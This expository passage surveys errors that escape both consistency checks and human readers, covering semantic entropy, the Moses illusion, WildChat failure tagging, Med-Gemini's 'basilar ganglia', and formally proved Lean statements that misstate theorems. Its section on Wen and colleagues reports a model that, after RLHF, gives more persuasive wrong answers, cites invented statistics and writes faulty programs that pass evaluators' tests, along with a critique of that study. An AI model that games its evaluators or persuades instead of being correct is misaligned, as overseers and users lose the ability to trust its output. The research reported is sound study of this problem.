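Suppose a model reads a report of a drug trial with a p-value of 0.03, and a user asks the model three questions, ten times each.

| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many patients dropped out? (The report doesn't say.) | "12" four times, "21" three times, "15" twice, "9" once | 1.28 | No |
| Is the result below the 0.05 threshold? | "Yes" ten times | 0 | Yes |
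| How probable is it that the drug has no effect? | "3%" ten times | 0 | No |

The first row would make the user suspicious. A method that measures only agreement can't distinguish the other two, the last of which is the category error from the misreading of p-values. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that this happens because entropy compares a model's answer with other answers the same model might give, not with the world.

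Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected real errors of this kind. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's standard answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The failure follows almost from the definition, since semantic entropy measures disagreement and they had selected errors without any. More worryingly, across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that continues, a growing share of the errors in better models will be errors that repeated sampling cannot detect.

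Asking a different model may help. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B also made one on only 9.6%. Llama is five times larger, though, so the low overlap may simply reflect its broader knowledge.

Asking the same question in a different context can also help. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that models answered correctly every time and put them after a short text, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some of the answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these still passed the threshold that best separated certain answers from uncertain ones. Sampling only the child's version could miss such an error, but comparing its answers with those to the plain version would reveal it.

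Whether comparing answers exposes the error behind the mean region of 2.4 depends on which questions the user asks. Suppose the survey has 1,000 rows. If the user asks for the column total, the model will give 2,400, which fits a mean of 2.4. The means of the first and second halves of the file will also average 2.4. Arithmetical checks like these miss the category error because region codes can be added and averaged like any other numbers. But if the user reverses the numbering, so that west is 1 and north is 4, the mean becomes 2.6. A fact about where people live could not depend on how the regions are numbered. This check takes a minute and needs no answer key, but users are unlikely to think of it unless they already suspect that the numbers are only labels.

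## Experiments on whether people notice errors in model output

Readers use checks such as renumbering the regions only when they already have a doubt. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how often readers fail to notice that a sentence conflicts with something they know. Most of this research predates language models, but it helps explain what happens when people check a model's output.

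### Moses and the ark

In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) reports that 81% missed the error, even though they had read the question aloud. Across four questions of this kind, 52% missed the error. When the experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon, almost everyone noticed.

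The Moses question has a false premise but no category error, since Moses is the kind of being who could have taken animals on board. Another of Bohan's examples, which asks whether a man can marry his widow's sister, is closer to a category error, because a man who has a widow is dead and a dead man is not the kind of thing that can marry. Nearly 90% of people answered "yes" to this question.

One explanation is that people might notice the mistake but, out of politeness, answer the question they think the experimenter meant to ask. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) tested this in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* by adding a "can't say" option and telling participants that some questions had no answer. The 98 students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the 20 faulty questions and chose "can't say" for about 2 of the 20 sound ones.

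Not knowing the correct names explains little of the effect. In a second experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach asked 200 people afterwards for the correct names. Leaving out the questions where someone didn't know the name reduced the rate of Moses answers only from 54% to 52%. Offering money for accuracy also made little difference. Students who could earn up to €12, and lost 30 cents per wrong answer, gave 8.1 Moses answers out of 20, compared with 9.6 for students with no money at stake.

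The usual explanation is shallow processing, in which readers work out only as much of a sentence's meaning as they seem to need. In one version of this account, they compare a few features of a word with what they remember and accept the word when enough features match. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament leaders to whom God spoke, so readers accept Moses in Noah's place. Bohan describes an experiment that supports this version. People noticed 70% of the errors when they had just answered a question about which sea Moses parted, which reminded them how he differs from Noah, and 58% when they had answered an irrelevant question.

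The key claim of this research, according to the review *Good enough processing*, is that people read superficially unless the task requires more. The experiments with money suggest a limit to this, because wanting to read carefully did not help people much. Telling staff to check a model's output carefully may therefore help less than a company expects.

### Where to bury the survivors

Barton and Sanford (1993) gave people a short story about a tourist flight that crashes on the border between France and Spain. The story ends by asking where the authorities should bury the survivors. Only 33% of readers noticed that survivors are alive. When the accident was a bicycle crash, 80% noticed.

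Barton and Sanford concluded that readers first check whether a word suits the situation. "Survivors" suits a plane crash so well that readers hardly examine it. It suits a bicycle crash less well, so they look at it more closely. In another experiment with the plane crash, 66% of readers noticed the problem with "survivors", but only 23% did when the text said "surviving dead". The second phrase contradicts itself, but "dead" suits a plane crash even better. (Detection of the plain word was twice as high as in the first experiment, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves.)

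Readers noticed the problem less often when "injured", "wounded" or "maimed" replaced "survivors". When asked to define the words, people mentioned being alive only for "survivors" and took it for granted for the other three. This fits Magidor's account of category errors as failed presuppositions.

The same seems to apply to the mean region. The word "mean" fits a table of forty averages, just as "survivors" fits a plane crash, and the table is presented as if every column contained quantities.

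Readers also notice an error more often when the sentence emphasizes it. In one study that Bohan reviews, readers noticed 91% of the errors in sentences like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", but 66% in sentences like "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". Putting the wrong name in underlined capitals had a similar effect (87%, compared with 68% when the capitals were elsewhere). If a model wrote "the mean region rose from 2.4 to 2.6 after the second mailing", the sentence would draw attention to the rise, so readers would probably check the two numbers and not whether a mean region makes sense.

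It is less clear whether readers register an error that they don't report. *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* (Bohan and Sanford, 2008), an eye-tracking study, found signs of disruption only when readers also reported the anomaly. *Shallow semantic processing of text* (Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman, 2007) did find evidence in eye movements that readers detected anomalies as they read. If Bohan and Sanford are right, readers who miss an error don't even vaguely sense that something is wrong, so they have no reason to reread the sentence.

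### Illusions that models share

Language models may be prone to some of the same illusions as people. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with Dutch readers on short stories containing the word "again" or "too". In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple. The next morning, she "again" eats an apple. The story is incoherent because "again" presupposes that she had eaten an apple before. Earlier experiments found that people read such a passage more easily if the word "apple" had already appeared, even in a sentence denying that Megan ate one, an effect psychologists call a coherence illusion.

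Takmaz and colleagues measured each model's surprisal at the critical word, which is −log₂ *p* for a word to which the model assigns probability *p*. In the stories with "again", surprisal rose in this order:

| What Megan did first | Is "again ate an apple" coherent? | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Ate a yellow apple, did not eat a green apple | Yes | Lowest |
| Ate a yellow apple, did not eat a green pear | Yes | Second lowest |
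| Ate a yellow pear, did not eat a green apple | No | Second highest |
| Ate a yellow pear, did not eat a green pear | No | Highest |

The models distinguished coherent stories from incoherent ones, but the irrelevant apple lowered their surprisal for the incoherent story. For the two models that Takmaz and colleagues compared with eye-tracking data, higher surprisal was associated with longer fixations by human readers.

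Misusing "again" is not a category error, and the largest of these models had only about nine billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that the same context can make some errors both more likely and harder to notice. An earlier mention of apples makes a model more likely to write the incoherent sentence and a person less likely to notice it.

### Training on approval

RLHF trains a model on human approval, which could make the model's errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

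Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements and didn't tell them which version of the model had produced an answer.

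For the reading task, they trained the model with two reward models, programs that predict human approval. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this type, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests instead, because people in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

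The table shows the share of all judgements that were wrong and the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Wrong judgements, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
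| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but its accuracy hardly changed. In the first setting, they misjudged the trained model's outputs more than half the time. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators had not become lazier.

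Before training, the model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, and evaluators noticed the inconsistency. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, so evaluators lost that clue. Its faulty programs were also harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

One of Wen and colleagues' examples contains a category error in the loose sense, though they did not count such errors. The trained model generated an argument that a change in academic publishing would increase publishers' funds, supported by invented statistics about billions of dollars in gains to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics. Even if the figures had been real, they would not have supported the claim, because a gain to a national economy is not income for publishers. The evaluator apparently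 missed both problems.

### What the trained model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found two serious problems with the reading task. During training, the program cut each story to its first few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of the examples, the shortened story did not contain the answer. The reward models also scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

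The model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little except the model's persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the setting with the general reward and gave both models the full story. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original.

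It isn't certain that the missing text caused the original result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance. But the pattern they were trying to explain, rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return, so the choice of model or the prompting must also have mattered. They did not rerun the other reading setting or the programming task, where the program had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

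The original authors answered that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human reviewers who have no time to check a long text. They added that widely used training software often cuts long inputs, and that many companies, though perhaps not the leading ones, still have this problem. They stand by their conclusion but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended deception. Some reviewers certainly can't check a source, so the experiment does represent a real situation. But the paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

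The critique doesn't undermine the human evaluators' judgements, since they had the stories in front of them. The study still shows that training a model to please a judge who can't check its answers can produce errors that people accept more often, but not that ordinary RLHF does this or how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues agree that the general risk is plausible, and say that optimising for the approval of users rather than paid annotators has already misled people in real products.

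They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors were. Suppose those errors were as convincing as the ones in the original study. Before training, 51% of answers would be wrong and readers would accept 46.7% of those, so 24% of all answers would be unnoticed errors. After training, 28% would be wrong and readers would accept 70.2% of those, or 20% of all answers. Readers would miss slightly fewer errors overall but would be much less likely to catch any given error.

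Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained.

### Long explanations and confident wording

People can trust a model more than they should even when it has had no special training. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, which users don't normally see.

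They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The model's internal probabilities thus contained information about its errors that its explanations didn't pass on to readers.

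In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to be meaningful.

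People gave much lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure". Such wording could be useful if it matched the model's internal confidence. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study, said that with some changes developers could train models to help users distinguish fact from fiction. Steyvers and colleagues had only simulated such a system, by keeping the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence and discarding the rest. In the remaining ratings, people judged the model's accuracy better, but they did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly themselves.

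Better wording would not expose an error that a model makes consistently, such as the misread p-value. The model's internal confidence in such an answer is probably high, so reporting that confidence accurately would make readers trust the error more.

One of the sample explanations contains a category error in the loose sense. The question was what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity", but its short, confident explanation was that "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions". Collisions conserve total momentum, so the explanation gives velocity a property that belongs to momentum. The moving cart weighs 1.5 kg and the other 0.5 kg, so the pair moves off at three-quarters of the original speed. The experiment scored only the final answer, so a participant who was convinced by this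 explanation counted as a good judge.

Fluency has less predictable effects than length. Speckmann and Unkelbach mention research in which people fell for the Moses illusion less often when the text was harder to process, presumably because they read more carefully. That suggests a model's smooth prose makes its errors harder to notice. But Wen and colleagues found that evaluators missed more errors in programs that were hard to read, because they stopped following the logic and relied on a few tests. Perhaps difficulty makes people read more closely only up to a point, after which they give up.

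### Experts and lay readers

The people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues mostly had no specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice questions, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Choosing a different answer made their results slightly worse, because they were right 33% of the time when they did so, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

Experts should notice more errors, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a study in which expertise reduced the Moses illusion. Reading skill may matter too, since Hannon and colleagues found that less-skilled readers had particular difficulty reporting self-contradictory phrases such as "tranquillizing stimulants".

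But knowing the relevant fact is not enough, since people who know that Noah built the ark still miss the error about half the time when a question names Moses instead. Experts may do better because they quickly recall how similar things differ, as people did when they had just been thinking about the sea that Moses parted. A statistician who has spent years correcting the misreading of p-values will probably notice it in a model's answer, but a medical researcher who uses p-values every week may not.

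Wen and colleagues used evaluators with relevant experience, but the programmers among them still accepted 30% of the faulty programs before the model's RLHF training and 48% after it. The study did not compare evaluators of different ability, so its results don't show how many more of the faulty programs a professional programmer would have caught.

### What a time limit hides

A story of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but the evaluators had only three minutes. They could search for a relevant passage but not read the whole story, so their error rates are those of people who skim. The programmers used about nine of their ten minutes. The time limit was short enough to affect the results in both tasks, and these figures don't measure how many errors people would still have missed after half an hour.

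An error that someone overlooks in three minutes may not be hard to detect, which matters for judging how serious the misses were. Barton and Sanford's readers were surprised when the experimenters pointed out the survivors, because the mistake was obvious once they saw it. Most of the faulty programs would probably have failed within seconds on the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

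The laboratory also differs from ordinary use in some ways that make errors easier to notice and others that make them harder. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and errors were common. Half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were faulty, and Steyvers and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 55% of the time. Someone who has received fifty good answers in a row is probably less alert. But users outside the laboratory can spend a day on an important answer, look up a source, ask a colleague or have another model review it. They also often know what they wanted, whereas participants judge answers to someone else's questions.

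Even with more time, these experiments would not reveal every kind of error, because each needs an answer key. The key for the reading task came from three to five people who had no time limit. If they all shared a mistaken assumption, the key would include it, and an evaluator who noticed the mistake would be marked wrong.

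## Errors found in everyday use and published work

Participants in laboratory experiments know they are looking for errors, whereas most people who use a chatbot only want an answer. Saved conversations give some idea of how these users react when the answer is bad. Published papers are also useful because an error in print has a publication date and a known set of people who could have caught it.

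### A hundred thousand conversations

WildChat is a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators gave people free access to the chatbot in return for permission to publish their conversations with identifying details removed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to tag 100,000 of the English conversations as successes or failures. These conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4.

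Of the 62,557 conversations tagged as failures, 12% were visible failures, in which the user complained, corrected the model or repeated the request. Another 79% were invisible, because the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The other 9% were mixed, with the user reacting to one problem but not to another. A company that looked only at complaints and corrections would miss most failures.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types, three of which are relevant to category errors. In a "confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer without hedging and the user accepts it. For example, a user asks how probable it is that a drug has no effect, the model answers with the p-value, and the user thanks it.

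In a "silent mismatch", the model gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask. For example, someone buying a fence might give the dimensions of a field and get back its area, which is also a category error in the loose sense. Most silent mismatches are probably ordinary misunderstandings, since they were especially common in creative writing.

A "contradiction unravel" is an incoherent inference in which the model contradicts something it wrote earlier without acknowledging the change. This type was rare, but it tended to occur with confidence traps. Confidence traps and silent mismatches each appeared in more conversations than all the visible failures combined. Potts and Sudhof did not count category errors separately.

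### What "invisible" covers

A user can notice an error, give no sign of it, and look the answer up elsewhere. The most common of the eight types, the "walkaway", is a conversation that ends with neither a solution nor a complaint, so it includes users who saw the failure and gave up. The instructions for the tagging model did not separate these users from those who missed the error, because they defined an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or did not react to.

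Many users also had no opportunity to react, because in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message. In the longer conversations, 50% of the failures were invisible.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many invisible failures came from people who wrote only once. If all 13,189 visible and mixed failures came from longer conversations, where they made up half of the failures, those conversations also contained about 13,000 invisible ones. The remaining 36,000 or so would have come from single-message conversations. A sample of single-message conversations, 41.7% of which failed, gives a lower estimate of about 26,000. On either estimate, the user never replied to more than half of the 49,368 invisible failures.

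### Models as judges

Potts and Sudhof first had two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read and tag the conversations, but their tags differed too often. They then split the work into two stages. Three models marked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. The final tagger received only a summary of these signals, not the conversation.

The table shows how well Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed under each method. The measure is Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

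| Tag | Summaries only | Conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, invisible, mixed or no failure | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Confidence trap | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Silent mismatch | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Contradiction unravel | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Walkaway | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The higher agreement figures are less reassuring than they look. Two people who read the same notes about a meeting will agree about it more than two people who attended, even if the notes are wrong. For the signal "factual error", which matters most here, κ was only 0.49. When the two models read the conversations themselves, they agreed only 49% of the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway.

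Potts and Sudhof argue that their tagger can detect failures reliably because it is far more capable than the models of 2023 and 2024. That is plausible for mistakes that newer models no longer make. But if newer models share a misconception with the older ones, the tagger will mark the conversation as a success. Potts and Sudhof report no comparison of the final tags with human verdicts, and they explain that a person may need to do extensive research to review even one conversation.

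They also had a catch-all type for failures that fit no other description. It came up in only 10 conversations, which they take as a sign that their scheme misses few types of failure. But the catch-all would also leave out any failure the tagger didn't recognise.

### The same requests, newer models

Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to see whether these results were specific to old models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

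The fall is good evidence that newer models fail less often on requests like these, although Opus 4.6 judged its own answers along with the others. The persistence of invisible failures means much less, because each conversation ended with the model's answer and no user was there to react to it.

The tagging models found an unstated assumption about the request in 16% of the original answers and 10% of Sonnet 4.6's. A category error in such an assumption can easily go unnoticed, but the taggers hardly agreed on which answers made such assumptions (κ = 0.20).

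### Skilled users

In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof looked at whether skilled chatbot users let fewer failures pass. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025, using a larger version of WildChat. After they removed two big groups of unusual conversations, 20,969 remained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's skill in each one on a four-level scale.

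The table compares the lowest level with the highest. The "mixed" row is the remainder after the other two rows, and the last row follows from the rows above it.

| | Least skilled | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Visible share of those failures | 12% | 59% |
| Invisible share | 86% | 22% |
| Mixed share | 2% | 19% |
| All conversations with a failure the user let pass | 21% | 26% |

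Potts and Sudhof emphasise the drop in the invisible share of failures, but the skilled users set harder tasks and ran into failures far more often. Many of those failures were mixed. The skilled users reacted to many more problems than the least skilled users did, but still let at least one pass in slightly more of their conversations.

The result is also partly built into the skill rating. The rating model rated users higher for habits such as refining an answer over several messages, and lower for passive acceptance. Correcting an answer therefore makes a user look skilled and also makes the failure visible.

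Potts and Sudhof adjusted for conversation length and task difficulty, but the adjustment doesn't remove this overlap. After the adjustment, each step up in skill doubled the odds that a failure was visible. Each step up in difficulty, on a five-point scale, cut those odds by more than a third. Users of equal skill thus gave fewer signs of noticing failures when the work was harder.

Potts and Sudhof did not measure subject knowledge, which is different from skill with chatbots. Two well-documented cases show that specialists do let nonsense through.

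### "Basilar ganglia"

In May 2024, Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of medical models. One of the models had written a report on a head scan that mentioned an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood). There are no basilar ganglia in the brain, though there are basal ganglia, which help to control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem.

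*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Yang, Xu, Sellergren and colleagues, 2024) presents this report as an example of a correct one. Google's blog post highlighted the finding in green as something the original radiologist had missed. Experiments on readers suggest that emphasis helps people notice a wrong word, but here it may have drawn attention to the radiologist's oversight instead.

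The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that the paper had more than 50 authors and that medical professionals reviewed it before publication. None of them caught the term, although they weren't generally careless. In one of the paper's chest X-ray examples, a radiologist objected to an arguably subtler mistake than a nonexistent body part. The model had reported an increased front-to-back diameter of the chest from only a frontal image, but doctors usually judge that from a side view.

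The grading method may have contributed. A radiologist who compared 92 of the model's head and neck reports with the originals judged mainly whether each would lead to the right care. By that standard, a reader who takes "basilar" to mean "basal" has no reason to mark a report down.

Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also works on AI, read the paper after seeing its authors promote it, and noticed the term "basilar". He told Google on LinkedIn and contacted the authors. Google changed the word to "basal" in the blog post without announcing it, and employees told him it was a typo. After Moore complained publicly, Google restored the original word and added an explanation in a caption. There, Corrado and Barral (*Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, 2024) call "basilar" a common mis-transcription that the model learned from its training data, and maintain that the report's meaning is unchanged.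 The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its story in August 2025, about fifteen months after the launch.

If Google's explanation is right, this was only a wrong word. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* describes it as a conflation of two distinct brain structures, which would make it a category error in the loose sense because it confuses a blood vessel with a part of the brain itself. The phrase alone isn't enough to tell which account is right.

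Google interprets the report charitably, as Davidson's listener does with "yawl", and the reviewers probably did the same without noticing. But a doctor who silently corrects the term is choosing between two parts of the brain's anatomy, and The Verge points out that doctors typically treat problems in the two very differently.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A scanning electron microscope forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons over a surface. Taken literally, "vegetative electron microscopy" is a category error in the strict sense, because it applies a property of plants and cells to an imaging method.

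Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated accidents. In the 1950s, *Bacteriological Reviews* printed articles in two columns, and the later digitisation of two of these articles joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. This was apparently a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

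The first recorded objection came about five years after the 2017 paper. In November 2022, a Russian chemist used PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research, to flag the phrase in another article (Retraction Watch, 2025). The chemist mentioned it to Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, and Magazinov found several more articles containing the phrase through Google Scholar. By April 2025, the count of such articles was 22.

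Reviewers and editors at several journals let the phrase through, but it isn't clear how closely they read the papers. Investigators treat the phrase as a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fake research. Springer Nature retracted the article that the chemist had flagged, citing concerns that included compromised peer review.

An Elsevier journal published a paper containing the phrase in February 2024, more than a year after the chemist's comment. When Retraction Watch asked about it, Elsevier answered that the editor-in-chief was content with the phrase as a shorter way of writing "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The sample was cellulose made by bacteria, and Magazinov mocked the idea that this is a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction. The editor had seen the exact words and accepted them because he had found an interpretation that seemed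 to make sense.

Language models have also learned the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues asked several models to continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training.

The snippets came from the papers where the error began, so the test doesn't show how often a model would write the phrase in other contexts. It also doesn't show which of the 22 papers a model helped to write. It does show how a model can come to consistently repeat an error made by people and scanning software, and asking the model again would not expose it.

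### An invented disease

The scientists in a case that drew wide attention in 2026 had even less excuse. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they put two blog posts and two preprints about it online. (A preprint is a paper that its authors release before peer review.)

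The hoax papers on bixonimania, an invented condition, contain obvious signs that they are fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the papers include thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper states that all of it is made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing bixonimania as a real condition, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

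Some scientists then cited the preprints in their own work, apparently without reading them. Bixonimania is made up, but it is not a category error, because a disease is the kind of thing that can cause sore eyes. Anyone who opened the preprints could have discovered that the disease was invented, even without medical training.

### Errors with nothing to search for

Each of these errors left a distinctive term that anyone can search for. One chemist's observation was enough for Magazinov to find other papers. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that scans 130 million articles a week for known warning signs, now checks for "vegetative electron microscopy" automatically. As Snoswell and colleagues point out, such tools can find only errors that someone has already discovered.

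Errors such as the mean region of 2.4 or a misread p-value contain no distinctive term, only ordinary words and numbers that also appear in thousands of correct papers. The errors that become famous are therefore likely to be the ones that look strange out of context, which are probably among the easiest to catch.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from such cases. Withdrawn papers are no better a guide, because authors and journals withdraw only work in which somebody has found a problem. A capture-recapture estimate would need two independent searches, and Magazinov's was not independent because it began with the chemist's tip.

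The conversation data have the same gap, since 79% is the invisible share of only the failures that the tagging models detected. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 37,443 conversations tagged as successes contained an error that both the user and the taggers missed. The tags would be the same, and the invisible share would rise only to 87%, but the number of invisible failures would rise from about 49,000 to about 87,000.

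## Machine-checked mathematics and statements that mean something else

A misread p-value goes unnoticed unless a reader catches it. Mathematicians can avoid relying on readers in this way by writing a proof in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. In 2026, AI systems became good at writing such proofs, including proofs of famous theorems. Machine checking leaves little room for error in a proof, but the formal statement can still mean something other than what its readers think.

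### What Lean guarantees

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean's type checker checks proofs the same way it checks other expressions. A proof sets out how a formal statement follows from a few axioms, and a program called the kernel checks each step.

Lean's logical rules are about as safe as the ones mathematicians already use. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 paper in which B. Werner shows how to translate ordinary set theory into type theory of Lean's kind and back. The translation back needs the extra assumption that some very large sets exist. A mathematician who accepts that assumption has little reason to distrust the rules.

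Hales also describes how the work has sped up. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. Four days later OpenAI announced that a solution to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a Lean proof with the result.

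These theorems are proved, but as *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference warns, Lean can establish only that a formal statement follows from the axioms, not that it is the statement somebody intended. The kernel can't access the paper the formal statement is supposed to match.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that seem to state it: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 would fix it.

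This statement is false, but it isn't a category error, since 0 is the right kind of thing to cube. The mistake is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean, and anyone who tried would soon discover the mistake.

Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) give three formal versions of the extreme value theorem. By this theorem, a continuous function *f* on a non-empty compact set *K* (for example, an interval that includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum somewhere in *K*.

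| Version | Formal claim | Is it provable? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | *K* is not empty, so some *x* in *K* has *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | Yes |
| Missing condition | The same, but *K* may be empty | No, because an empty set contains no *x* |
| Swapped order | For every *y* in *K*, some *x* in *K* has *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | Yes, by choosing *x* = *y* |

All three versions pass the type checker. The version with the swapped order is true, but it has nothing to do with maxima. Its proof would pass every mechanical check, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name would think Lean had verified something deep. A successful proof therefore shows that a formal statement is true, but the statement may still be too weak to be interesting.

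### Four questions about AI-written code

A person who writes a Lean proof usually wants it to be valid. The Lean Language Reference advises more suspicion towards AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, and puts them in the same class as code that deliberately tricks the user or exploits bugs. Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before relying on such code, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all of them:

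1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
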